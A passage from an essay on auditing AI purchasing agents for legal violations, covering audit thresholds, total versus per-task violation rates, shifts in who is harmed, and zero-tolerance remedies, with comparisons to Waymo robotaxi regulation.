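A strict standard is also more practical for agents than for people, because an auditor can have an agent complete 3,000 trial purchases, which no employer could ask of a job applicant.

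#### A looser rate

If human conduct is bad enough, requiring a very low violation rate could do harm by delaying a better agent. Suppose human buyers break the law in 2% of purchases. An agent that broke it in 1% would halve the number of violations but would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.1%. In the statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of US state highway safety officials, complains that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record.

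The benefit depends on the agent replacing people. An agent with half the human violation rate will cause more total violations if it makes more than twice as many purchases as the people it replaced. Zipper raises the same concern about robotaxis, which could increase total driving. An audit of the agent can establish only its violation rate, so workload records are needed to show how many tasks it took over and how many it added.

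Replacing humans with AI agents may also change who is harmed. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an objector who says a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that cancer would have killed people anyway. The objection is strongest when the agent exposes people to a danger they did not face before. An auditor can check for this by estimating violation rates separately for each group of possible victims, but each group then needs enough cases to support its own estimate.

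#### Zero tolerance

For crimes such as bribery, a regulator might refuse to tolerate any violations. Sampling cannot verify a rate of zero, but the regulator can require a company to investigate every known violation and show that its correction worked. NHTSA took a similar approach with Waymo. It began investigating after a single reported incident, without first asking whether human drivers did worse, and later questioned the remedy because incidents continued.

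A regulator could test such a remedy statistically. To show that Waymo's cars pass fewer than 0.1% of stopped school buses, an auditor would need 2,995 independent encounters without a violation. If the cars met a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles, the fleet would have that many encounters in about 15 weeks of school at its 2025 mileage. The auditor would need sensor records from every encounter, not just a count of citations.
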